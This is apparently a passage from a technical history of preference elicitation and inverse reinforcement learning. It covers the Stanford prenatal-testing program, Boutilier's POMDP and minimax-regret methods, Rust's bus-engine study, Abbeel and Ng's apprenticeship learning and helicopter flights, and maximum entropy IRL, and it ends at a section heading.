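In the invented example, 40 per cent of patients would do better with the medicine, by 0.05 on average, so the expected loss from recommending the operation is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If the threshold is 0.03, the program recommends the operation without asking anything. If the threshold is 0.01, it asks the question at 0.8 and then stops, because either answer determines which treatment to recommend.

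### How the program performed

Chajewska and colleagues estimated the prior from four fifths of the women and tested the program on the rest, rotating the groups so that every woman served as a test case. They repeated this for each possible age of the mother, since age changes the probability of Down's syndrome. They also tried two thresholds for stopping. The ranges in the table cover the different ages.

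| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Most questions in any case | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility lost | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss in any case | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A full interview would have needed a series of gambles for every outcome, and therefore far more questions. The early questions were also easy, because people make most of their mistakes close to their point of indifference. The probability in the first gamble was on average 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, and in the third it was still 0.13 away. Short interviews may have another advantage. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues later argued in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* that each extra question provides information but also leads people to adapt to the task, which makes their answers less useful for forecasting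 what they do elsewhere.

The average losses are numerically small, but how serious they are depends on the scale. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues had used the same database with a scale on which 1 was a healthy birth after a healthy, fully informed pregnancy and 0 was the woman's own death. On that scale, a loss of 0.01 is as bad as replacing a 1 per cent chance of the best outcome with a 1 per cent chance of death. A loss of 0.28 is very serious, so at least one woman evidently received poor advice under the looser threshold.

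The test used stored utility functions instead of patients to answer the program's questions, so fatigue and inconsistency could not affect the answers. The results show that answers to a few well-chosen questions can be enough to find a good plan, but the test did not measure how often real patients would answer those questions correctly.

The 1998 study had shortened the interview in a different way. It grouped 55 of the women's utility functions by the plans that suited them, and only four of 18 sensible plans were best for anyone. The researchers then built a tree of yes-or-no questions to sort new patients into these groups, with at most five questions for 45-year-olds and six for teenagers. A patient who reached the end of the tree got her group's plan, but not an estimate of how badly it might suit her, which the later program's stopping rule provided.

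### Planning several questions ahead

The value-of-information formula evaluates one question at a time. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, showed that this can make a program stop asking questions too early.

His example has seven outcomes and seven decisions. Decision 1 gives outcome 1 or 2 with equal chances, decision 2 gives outcome 2 or 3, and so on to decision 6, which gives outcome 6 or 1. Decision 7 gives outcome 7 for certain. The user loves one neighbouring pair among the first six outcomes, with utilities around 0.95, and cares little for the other four, at around 0.05. The program isn't told which pair, and all six pairs are equally likely. Outcome 7 has a utility of about 0.75.

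At the start, each of the first six decisions has an expected utility of 0.35, so the program would choose the safe decision 7, which has a utility of 0.75. Suppose it asks about outcome 6 and learns that the user loves it. The pair must then be 5 and 6 or 6 and 1. Decision 5 now has an even chance of yielding 0.95 or 0.5, for an average of 0.725, which is still below 0.75. If the user doesn't love outcome 6, the best average among the first six decisions is even lower. Neither answer changes the decision, so the question has no value by the formula. The same is true of every other single question, so the program recommends outcome 7 and stops.

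Yet two or three questions are enough to identify the pair and raise the utility from 0.75 to 0.95. Boutilier therefore treated the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a Markov decision process whose state the decision maker can't see and has to infer from evidence. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. The available actions are to ask a question, at a cost, or to make a final decision. If P is the program's current distribution over utility functions, the value of being in that position is

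V(P) = the larger of:

- the expected utility of the best decision now
- the highest value, over all questions q, of −c(q) + γ × (average of V after the answer to q)

where c(q) is the cost of the question and γ is the discount factor. Because V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of the questions that could follow it. In the example, Boutilier set the cost of a question at 0.02. Three questions cost 0.06, much less than the gain of 0.20.

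Boutilier acknowledged that one could extend the earlier program to look several questions ahead, but then it would have to do the calculations while the user waited. His method did them beforehand, which took more than three hours for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. The program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The calculations were only approximate, and he reported that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

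### Minimax regret

Both methods need a prior, and a new program may have no earlier users to learn one from. Wang and Boutilier instead chose questions by minimax regret, which requires only the range of possible utilities.

The regret of a decision is the utility a person loses by taking it instead of the decision that is best for them. Chajewska and colleagues averaged this loss over the prior. Minimax regret looks for the largest loss that any possible utility function would produce, and picks the decision for which it is smallest. In the treatment example, assume only that the utility of the limp lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1:

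| | Utility if u = 0.5 | Utility if u = 1 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Medicine | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

If the patient doesn't mind the limp at all, the operation's expected utility is 0.10 lower than the medicine's. If she minds it as much as the range allows, the medicine's expected utility is 0.15 lower than the operation's. The minimax regret rule therefore selects the operation, because its greatest regret is smaller. Checking the two extremes is enough to find the greatest regrets because the expected utilities are linear in u.

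Questions narrow the range. If the patient says that u is at least 0.7, the greatest regret of the medicine falls to 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and the recommendation changes. If she says u is below 0.7, the operation is certainly better and has no regret. The question therefore lowers the greatest possible regret from 0.10 to at most 0.05. Asking whether u is at least 0.8 would lower it to zero. A program can stop asking when the greatest possible regret is small enough, and that limit holds for every utility function consistent with the user's answers.

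*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, applied this approach to products with many possible configurations, where fixed constraints rule out some combinations of features. A program has to search for the best feasible product and the worst possible regret without listing every combination.

### Preferences without numbers

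Some preferences are easy to state but hard to express as a sum over attributes. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues give an example from prenatal testing. One can generally assume that a woman who has had a miscarriage would like to be able to conceive again, but the researchers thought this assumption wasn't safe for a woman who hasn't had one. Her preference about a future pregnancy depends on another attribute, whether she has had a miscarriage.

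Craig Boutilier, Ronen Brafman, Holger Hoos and David Poole introduced CP-nets in 1999 to record such conditional preferences. A CP-net is a diagram with one node for each attribute. An arrow from one attribute to another means that preferences about the second depend on the value of the first, and each node has a small table of preferences. A traveller might give these:

- I prefer a nonstop flight to one with a stop.
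- If the flight is nonstop, I prefer morning to evening.
- If it has a stop, I prefer evening to morning.

Each statement applies when all other attributes stay the same. Without using numbers or gambles, the three statements therefore rank all four flights from best to worst: nonstop in the morning, nonstop in the evening, evening with a stop, and morning with a stop.

But the statements often don't settle which of two options a person prefers. If the traveller adds that she prefers a low fare to a high one, the CP-net still can't compare a cheap flight with a stop to an expensive nonstop one. Her choice depends on how much she would pay to avoid the stop, which Keeney's trade-off questions and conjoint analysis measure. A CP-net also can't compare most gambles, so at best it could narrow down the prenatal plans.

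### Should a program assume that new users resemble earlier ones?

The main argument for a prior is that it distinguishes common preferences from rare ones. Suppose nine in ten earlier patients gave the limp a utility of 0.95 and the tenth gave it 0.5. The average is 0.905, so the medicine has an expected utility of about 0.953 and is clearly the better guess. A program that uses minimax regret still recommends the operation, because the range of possible utilities hasn't changed. If it gives that advice to everyone, nine patients in ten lose 0.075 in expected utility to protect the tenth from losing 0.15.

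A prior can also help detect mistakes. Chajewska and Koller suggest asking more questions when a person's answers look very unusual, in case she misunderstood or was tired. Hierarchical Bayesian models in conjoint analysis similarly use other people's answers to stabilize estimates based on a few erratic replies.

The same example also shows the drawback of a prior. The tenth patient may receive the wrong treatment without being asked a question, because the program calculates that people like her are too rare to justify one. The risk grows if the earlier patients differ from the new ones. All the women in the prenatal database had come to counselling at one centre in San Francisco and had not yet decided on a test. A program that used their answers in another country, or for women who had already ruled out termination, might make wrong predictions with high confidence. In the Stanford test,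 the predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the program tended to ask too many questions. But the test cases came from the same group of women as the prior.

The averages are also problematic because they combine utilities from different people's scales. The Stanford researchers dealt with this by giving everyone's scale the same end points, assuming that death is equally bad for all. Boutilier noted that averaging over utility functions requires assumptions of this kind. Minimax regret requires them too, because it compares losses under different utility functions.

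A prior seems worth having when many similar people face the same decision, if the program also checks the worst loss that the user's answers still allow. In medicine, answering an extra question or two is a small burden compared with getting the wrong treatment.

### Limits of the early programs

The problems were small. Stanford's full model of prenatal testing included six diseases and four tests, but the published experiments used one disease and two tests. Boutilier's largest example had 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, apart from an auction with 16 outcomes and 81 possible combinations of bids.

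Larger problems need utility functions with structure. Chajewska and Koller allowed for groups of attributes that overlap. Four attributes, A, B, C and D, with three levels each, give 81 outcomes. If the utility is the sum of one function of A, another of B and C, and another of C and D, 17 numbers determine all 81 utilities. It is hard to find out which attributes belong together. Earlier researchers had looked for simple sums in databases of utilities and rarely found them, and people can't easily say how their own utility function breaks down.

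Another weakness was the handling of errors in the answers. The Stanford program treated every reply as certainly correct, so one mistake could rule out a patient's true utility for the rest of the interview. Boutilier allowed for a fixed chance of error, 3 per cent in his examples, even though people make more mistakes when a gamble is close to their point of indifference. Neither approach deals with errors that come from the method of questioning itself. Kuppermann's interviewers had asked the women to value the same outcomes in two ways, with standard gambles and by marking a point on a line. Chajewska and Koller note that these methods are known to produce very different utilities, so they had to treat the answers as two separate databases.

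Finally, experts had to choose the attributes by hand. The program could measure how a woman felt about miscarriage or a later pregnancy, but not about anything outside its five attributes. It also didn't account for whether she had lived through an outcome herself. Chajewska and Koller mention evidence that people who have done so tend to rate the outcome higher than people who only imagine it, and they hoped to include such differences in later models.

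## Inverse reinforcement learning, from Ng and Russell's theorem to a helicopter

A woman could tell the prenatal program how she felt about an outcome, but a bee can't answer questions, and a skilled driver can't easily put her goals into numbers. Researchers therefore also tried to infer goals by watching behavior. Engineers and economists had worked on this problem long before artificial intelligence researchers named it inverse reinforcement learning.

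### Kalman's inverse problem

Control engineers usually write down an objective, such as keeping an aircraft on course with little use of the controls, and then compute the controller that meets it best. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which objectives a given controller is best for. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, had taken up a problem of this kind a year earlier. The problem mattered in practice because engineers often didn't know what objective to write down. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, quoted two engineers who had tried different objectives until they liked the result.

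A small example shows what the answer looks like. Suppose an aircraft is a distance x off course. It drifts back by itself at a rate a, and the pilot adds a correction u:

dx/dt = −ax + u

The pilot follows the rule u = −Kx, so a larger K means stronger corrections. Assume that he wants to minimise the total over time of Qx² + u², where Q is the weight on being off course and the weight on effort is 1. His rule is then optimal exactly when

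Q = K(K + 2a)

If a is 1, a pilot with K = 2 behaves as though Q were 8, and a pilot with K = 3 behaves as though Q were 15. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, because multiplying both by ten would not change the best rule.

Kalman considered only linear systems and quadratic objectives like this one. Some such restriction is essential because, as Obermayer and Muckler pointed out, an engineer who may pick any objective can find one that makes even an unstable controller optimal.

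Obermayer and Muckler, working under a NASA contract, applied Kalman's mathematics to people. Other researchers had already fitted equations to the way human operators track a moving signal, and Obermayer and Muckler calculated which objectives would make those equations optimal. With several variables, they had too few equations to find every weight in the objective, so they assumed some were zero. Some of the other weights came out negative, as though the operators wanted larger errors, and the results were inconsistent between cases. Most conditions had only one subject, so this is weak evidence that people don't optimise. The operators may also have been minimising something other than squared error.

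### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it. A replacement cost several thousand dollars, but an old engine cost more to run and could break down with passengers on board. Rust tried to infer from Zurcher's decisions how he weighed these costs, including the loss of customers' goodwill after a breakdown, which the company's accounts did not record.

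Zurcher gave Rust maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Zurcher had replaced engines after more than 200,000 miles on average. A replacement cost about 9,500 dollars on the newer buses and 7,500 on an older type. The higher price should have made him wait longer, but he replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust presumed from this that the newer buses' running costs rose faster with mileage.

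To get numbers, he used a procedure with one calculation nested inside another:

1. Guess how running costs rise with mileage.
2. Work out the best replacement policy for someone with those costs, taking future months into account.
3. Calculate how probable Zurcher's actual decisions would be under that policy. (As in McFadden's model of commuters, a random part stands for what Zurcher could see and Rust could not.)
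4. Change the guess and repeat until the decisions are as probable as possible.

Rust remarked in a footnote that operations researchers start from an objective and derive a policy, while he was solving the "inverse" problem. He defended the assumption that Zurcher chose well by noting that Zurcher had more than 20 years of experience. But Rust had no data on breakdowns or routine maintenance costs, so he could estimate the total running cost but not how much of it was lost goodwill. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, found discrepancies in how Rust and others had processed the data, but these changed the estimates only modestly.

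### Russell's proposal

The three-page paper *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought the problem into machine learning. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited the economists' work, including that of Rust and of Thomas Sargent, an economist who had estimated firms' demand for labour from their past decisions.

Russell's interest in inferring rewards was partly scientific. Biologists and psychologists were using reinforcement learning to model animals and people, but had to supply the reward function themselves. A foraging bee may weigh nectar against flying time, wind and predators, and nobody knows the weights in advance. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell hoped that inferring rewards would help to build such models, because reward functions are hard to specify by hand.

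The other, practical reason was that a machine could watch an expert, infer the reward, and find its own way of earning it, which researchers call apprenticeship learning. Copying the expert's actions is simpler, but a copied policy may be useless after a small change in the environment. If the corridor robot's wheels begin to slip sideways, the copied moves may fail, while a reward for reaching the charger still describes the task.

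### The inequality and its trivial solution

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards are consistent with an expert's policy. Assume that there are finitely many states and that the reward depends only on the current state. Put the rewards of all the states in a column R. Let P* be the table of transition probabilities when the expert chooses the actions. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next, so the column of values satisfies V = R + γP*V, and therefore

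V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. Every action in a state earns the same immediate reward, so actions differ only in where they lead. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the result from this fact. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative action a,

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here Pₐ is the table of transition probabilities for action a. In words, the expert's action must lead to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those from any other action.

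If every reward is zero, both sides are zero and the inequality holds. The same is true of any constant reward. An expert who is indifferent to every outcome has no reason to prefer one action to another, and so could behave in any way.

A two-state example shows how loosely the inequality constrains the reward. At each step, an agent chooses whether to be in state A or state B next, and the expert always chooses B. The inequality then reduces to a single condition, that B's reward is at least as high as A's.

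| Reward of A | Reward of B | Is always going to B optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes, but so is everything else |
| 0 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 99 | 100 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | No |

More demonstrations wouldn't help choose among these rewards, just as they wouldn't reveal how much the charger in the corridor was worth. But the choice matters when the situation changes. Suppose that moving from A to B now carries a penalty of 5, and γ is 0.9. If B's reward exceeds A's by 1, moving there for good brings a discounted gain of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the agent should move. If the difference is only 0.1, the gain is 0.9, and the agent should stay in A. Russell's argument that rewards transfer better than policies therefore applies only if the learner has found approximately the right reward.

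### Choosing one reward

Ng and Russell chose among the possible rewards with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a sum under linear constraints. It keeps the inequality above, limits every reward to a range such as −1 to 1, and maximises

(total advantage of the expert's actions over the next-best ones) − λ × (sum of the absolute rewards)

The advantage is the difference in the expected value of the next state, summed over all states. This term favours rewards under which departing from the expert's policy would greatly reduce expected value. The second term favours small rewards, ideally zero in most states, and λ sets the strength of that preference.

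In the two-state example, the advantage is B's reward minus A's, counted once for each state. The program gives A a reward of −1 and B a reward of 1 when λ is below 2, and gives both zero when λ is above 2. The values −1 and 1 come from the limits of the range and the assumption that mistakes should greatly reduce reward, not from anything the expert did.

Ng and Russell gave two more algorithms, one for problems with too many states to list and one for when the learner has only sample trajectories, not the whole policy. They tested the methods on small problems whose true reward they knew. One was a five-by-five grid with a reward in one corner and moves that sometimes went astray. With a suitable λ, the program came close to recovering that reward. Another was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak engine must rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill. The tests show that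 the algorithms work when the reward is simple and the expert is optimal. They were also favourable cases, because the λ term steers the solution towards a reward in a single place.

### Matching the expert without knowing the reward

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, both at Stanford, found a way to avoid much of this difficulty. Their 2004 paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begins with the example of driving. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well, with weights for speed, following distance, lane changes and so on.

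They assumed that someone can at least list the relevant features of a state, such as "in the right lane" or "in a collision", and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ is a feature with a value between 0 and 1, and the weights w are unknown. (Keeney warned Woodward-Clyde's committee about a weighted sum of much the same form.) A policy's feature expectations, written μ, are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the average return is the same weighted sum of their totals:

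return = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ

An invented example has two features, being in the right lane and being in a collision, and γ = 0.9, so that a feature that is always present has a total of 10. The expert keeps right but leaves the lane to avoid other cars, which gives her totals of (8, 0). The learner goes through the following loop:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations. Say that it drives erratically and gets (4, 1).
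2. Find the weights under which the expert beats all the learner's policies so far by the widest margin, with the squares of the weights summing to at most 1. Here the weights are 0.97 for the right lane and −0.24 for collisions.
3. If the margin is below a small number ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

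Under these weights, the learner's best policy might be to stay in the right lane and hit whatever is there, with totals of (10, 2). The expert must now beat both policies, and the weights change to 0.16 and −0.99. Collisions now matter most because they distinguish the expert from a driver who never leaves the lane. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the weights to a classifier that tells the expert apart from the learner's attempts. The calculation in step 2 is the same one that a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, uses to separate two sets of points.

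The learner doesn't need the true weights. Suppose it ends up with (7.9, 0.1), which is a distance of 0.14 from the expert's (8, 0). If the true weights are 0.3 and −0.7, the expert's return is 2.40 and the learner's is 2.30. Other weights would give a different gap, but as long as their absolute values sum to no more than 1, the gap can't exceed 0.14. In general,

|difference in return| ≤ distance between the feature expectations

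Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Sometimes no single policy on the list matches the expert, but the learner can match her on average by picking one of several at random before each run. A driver produced this way could be timid on one trip and reckless on the next. A person can instead review the policies and choose one.

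The guarantee depends on how well the features capture what the expert values. If the expert also slows down near schools but no feature records this, the learner can match the expert's total on every feature and still speed past schools. Abbeel and Ng showed that small omissions from the reward cause only correspondingly small losses, but leaving out schools could cause a large one.

### Five ways to drive

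Their first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. With a few demonstrations, the learner performed almost as well as the expert. A program that simply copied the expert's actions needed far more demonstrations, because it moved at random in cells the expert had not visited.

The second experiment used a simulated highway, where the learner's car always went faster than the traffic and could change lanes or drive on the verge. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. The program ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection. The table gives the discounted share of time in collision and the collision weight that produced the chosen policy.

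| Style | Demonstrator | Learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.08 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.23 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.11 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.11 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.01 |

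As far as the researchers could judge by watching, the learner reproduced every style. They couldn't measure its return because nobody had specified a true reward. The weights mostly make sense, but they also show the ambiguity. In the last style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane, and the program gave the left lane a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51, though nothing in the instructions for that style made the right lane worse.

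### What made the helicopter fly

The same group's best-known work was on a radio-controlled helicopter about four and a half feet long. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reported the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed, and the first autonomous funnels, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its nose or tail towards the centre. The papers give a more complicated account than the common description of this work as a success for inverse reinforcement learning.

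The reward had 24 features, such as squared errors in position and sudden changes in the controls. The team recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 algorithm to find the features' weights. Flying with the weights it produced along the way was often unsafe, so the team did the inference by hand. They followed the algorithm's idea, comparing the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and raising or lowering the weights of the features that differed most. For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which didn't happen in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty for changing the controls.

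A learned dynamics model, which predicts how the helicopter responds to its controls, was at least as important. The team fitted the model to a few minutes of a pilot's flying, computed a controller in simulation, and tested it in the air. If the helicopter flew badly, they refitted the model with the new data added and tried again, but they never needed more than three rounds.

By 2010 the method had changed considerably, and Abbeel, Coates and Ng used it to infer the trajectory that the pilot had been trying to fly (*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*). A pilot makes different mistakes on each attempt and flies some parts faster than others, so a simple average of the attempts may be a trajectory that no helicopter can follow. The researchers treated every demonstration as a noisy, unevenly timed copy of one intended trajectory, and their program searched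 for the trajectory and timing that best fit all the demonstrations. The pilot could also add advice, such as that the helicopter should stay in one place during a flip.

The program also used the aligned demonstrations to correct its general dynamics model. In violent manoeuvres, the model's predicted acceleration could be wrong by as much as three times the acceleration of gravity, partly because the model left out the air that the rotor sets in motion. The same errors recurred at the same points of a manoeuvre, so the program learned a correction for each point.

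| | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Learned from flight data | Learned, with corrections along the trajectory |
| Target trajectory | Specified by the researchers | Inferred from about five good demonstrations |
| Reward weights | Chosen by hand, guided by a pilot's flight | Chosen by the researchers |
| Controller | Computed from the model and reward | Computed, then revised 20 times a second in flight |

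In 2010 the reward simply penalised departures from the inferred trajectory, and the team found that a fairly wide range of such rewards worked well. They thought this was because the inferred trajectory, unlike many of their earlier hand-made targets, was close to one the helicopter could fly. The paper describes the inferred trajectory as part of a learned reward in a section heading, but elsewhere contrasts its approach with inverse reinforcement learning, which extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory". The weights that the 2004 algorithm was designed to find contributed little directly. Most of the success came from learned dynamics, inferred trajectories and established methods of optimal control.

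### Can a learner surpass its teacher?

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee partly supports the view that a machine can at best equal a person if it learns only by watching them. The guarantee limits the difference in return in both directions, so a policy that closely matches the expert's feature expectations can't be much better or much worse than the expert.

Their paper nevertheless claims performance "comparable to or better than" the expert's. This is possible because every policy the loop finds is optimal for some guess at the reward. If one of the guesses is right and the expert is imperfect, the corresponding policy will beat her. But the algorithm can't identify the right guess, so a person would have to recognise the better policy. The 2004 experiments did not show this improvement. The expert was already optimal in the grid, and the highway had no true reward for comparing the two drivers.

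In 2006 the helicopter flew twelve circuits of a funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. The researchers reported that expert pilots could sustain this performance for one or two circuits at most. The helicopter's advantage came from a computer that corrected the controls ten times a second to follow a circle the researchers had specified, so the flight provides little evidence about inferred goals.

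The 2010 result bears more directly on the objection, because the target came from a pilot's imperfect flights. Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* names the Stanford team's expert as Garett Oku. The helicopter performed "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, after the program had seen only demonstrations of flips. Abbeel and colleagues claimed that their controllers flew as well as their pilot and often better. The claim is the team's own, but a plausible explanation is that mistakes that vary between attempts largely cancel out, leaving a result closer to what the pilot intended than any single flight.

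Mistakes that a pilot makes every time do not cancel out. If he always drifts left halfway through a flip, the program cannot infer from the flights alone that he didn't mean to, which is why the advice about staying in one place was useful. Later researchers allowed for imperfect experts by assuming only that better behaviour is more probable, and others replaced demonstrations with comparisons.

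## Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Abbeel and Ng's learner tries to match the expert's feature totals, but very different behaviour can produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, give the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both figures by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it drives in circles for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

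Real drivers don't follow a single optimal policy either. Ziebart and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 35 per cent of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a popular route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places under six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow. At most eight students chose the same route under any one condition, and 15 changed route with the conditions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues explain in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that behaviour can look random because people know things the observer doesn't or because their decisions really are partly random.

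### Two earlier answers

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted outdoor robots to choose sensible routes across open ground. A person draws a path on a map, and the algorithm looks for terrain costs that give this path a lower total cost than every alternative. The required gap in cost grows with the difference between the paths, so a route that strays from the drawn path in two places may cost only slightly more, but one that strays in fifty must cost much more. The algorithm can violate these requirements at a penalty.

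After training on a single path drawn along a road in a satellite image, the planner followed roads in a new area. When the example path ran through trees, the planner chose routes hidden among trees. A program that instead learned to predict the next step directly was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its complete paths matched the examples poorly.

This method suits a designer who knows which path the robot should take. It has trouble with a driver who takes the bridge on Monday and the tunnel on Tuesday, because no fixed set of costs can make both routes clearly the best. It also gives no probabilities for the routes.

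Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), allowed for mistakes explicitly. They assumed that an expert in state s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / (sum of the same expression over all actions)

where Q(s, a) is the average return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. The parameter α expresses confidence in the expert. At zero every action is equally likely, and as α grows the best action becomes almost certain. The program starts from a prior over reward functions and updates it with each observed action, much as the prenatal testing program did with answers.

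Suppose a driver turns right at a junction three times out of three. Under one candidate reward, turning right is better by 1, and under another by only 0.1. Both satisfy Ng and Russell's inequality. With α = 2, the probability of turning right each time is 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.55 under the second. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the first has a probability of 0.80 after the three turns. With α = 20, that probability would be only 0.59. The evidence about the size of the reward therefore depends on an assumption about how often the driver makes mistakes.

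Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents that were nearly optimal, including one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. The tests involved no people, so they don't show whether human mistakes follow the formula.

### Choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a probability to each whole path instead of each action. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the feature totals match on average. Among all the distributions over paths that meet it, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is defined as

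H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero if one path is certain and highest if all paths are equally likely. In 1957, the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed maximising entropy to choose a distribution without assuming more than the data require.

Suppose a driver can get to work by three routes, with 0, 5 and 10 miles of motorway, and averages 6 miles. Many distributions have this average:

| | 0 miles | 5 miles | 10 miles | Entropy |
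|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never avoids the motorway | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Never takes the middle route | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Maximum entropy | 24% | 32% | 44% | 1.07 |

The first two rule out a route altogether, although an average of 6 miles gives no grounds for doing so.

To find the maximum, one introduces a multiplier θ for the average mileage and another, λ, for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. If fᵢ is the motorway mileage of route i, the maximum satisfies

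−ln pᵢ − 1 + θfᵢ + λ = 0

so pᵢ is proportional to e^(θfᵢ). With several features, there is one multiplier for each, and the general result is

P(path) = e^(R(path)) / Z

R(path) = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θₖfₖ

Here f₁ to fₖ are the path's feature totals, and Z is the sum of e^R over all available paths. The multipliers act as reward weights. In the example, θ is 0.061 per mile, so five more miles of motorway make a route about 1.36 times as probable. The result is exact if every action has only one possible outcome, which is a reasonable assumption for turns on a road map.

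This is McFadden's logit formula with whole paths as the options. The 2008 paper cites neither McFadden nor Luce. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) made the connection explicit by deriving the same distribution from a random utility model with Gumbel errors and no discounting.

### Fitting the weights

The maximum entropy weights are also the ones that make the observed paths most probable. To find them, a program repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction of the gradient:

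gradient = expert's average feature count − model's expected feature count

In the example, a weight of zero makes all three routes equally likely, with an average of 5 motorway miles. The gradient is the observed average minus the model's, 6 − 5 = 1, so the weight should rise. At a weight of 0.1, the model's average is 6.6 miles and the gradient is −0.6, so the weight should fall. The weight settles at 0.061, where the two averages match. Elo's rule similarly uses the actual score minus the expected score.

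For deterministic problems, this search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that falls short of the best solution. Ziebart and colleagues count this as an advantage over the models with noise at each action, which can have several such maxima.

A city has too many routes to list, so the program works backwards from the destination, computing at each junction the sum of e^R over all the ways of completing the trip. Comparing these sums gives the probability of each turn. The program then works forwards from the start to find how often drivers would take each road under the model, which gives the expected feature counts.

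### Noise over paths or at each turn

Ziebart and colleagues used a small example to show how their model differs from Ramachandran and Amir's. Three equally good paths lead from A to B. The driver first chooses between path 3 and a road that later divides into paths 1 and 2.

| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy over paths | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Noise at each action | 25% | 25% | 50% |

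With noise at each action, the two options at the first junction are equally likely, and paths 1 and 2 then split one half of the probability between them. The probabilities would differ on the return trip, even though the roads are the same. This model generally gives higher probability to paths with few junctions, so the path with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

But equal probabilities are not always sensible. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) objects that the maximum entropy model gives each of three equally good paths a probability of one third even if two of them largely overlap. Luce's axiom had the same problem with two nearly identical seaside resorts. If paths 1 and 2 differ by a single block, probabilities of 25 per cent for each of them and 50 per cent for path 3 may describe drivers better. The model with noise at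 each action gives these probabilities, but only by accident, since it would give the same ones if paths 1 and 2 separated after ten metres and never met again before B.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

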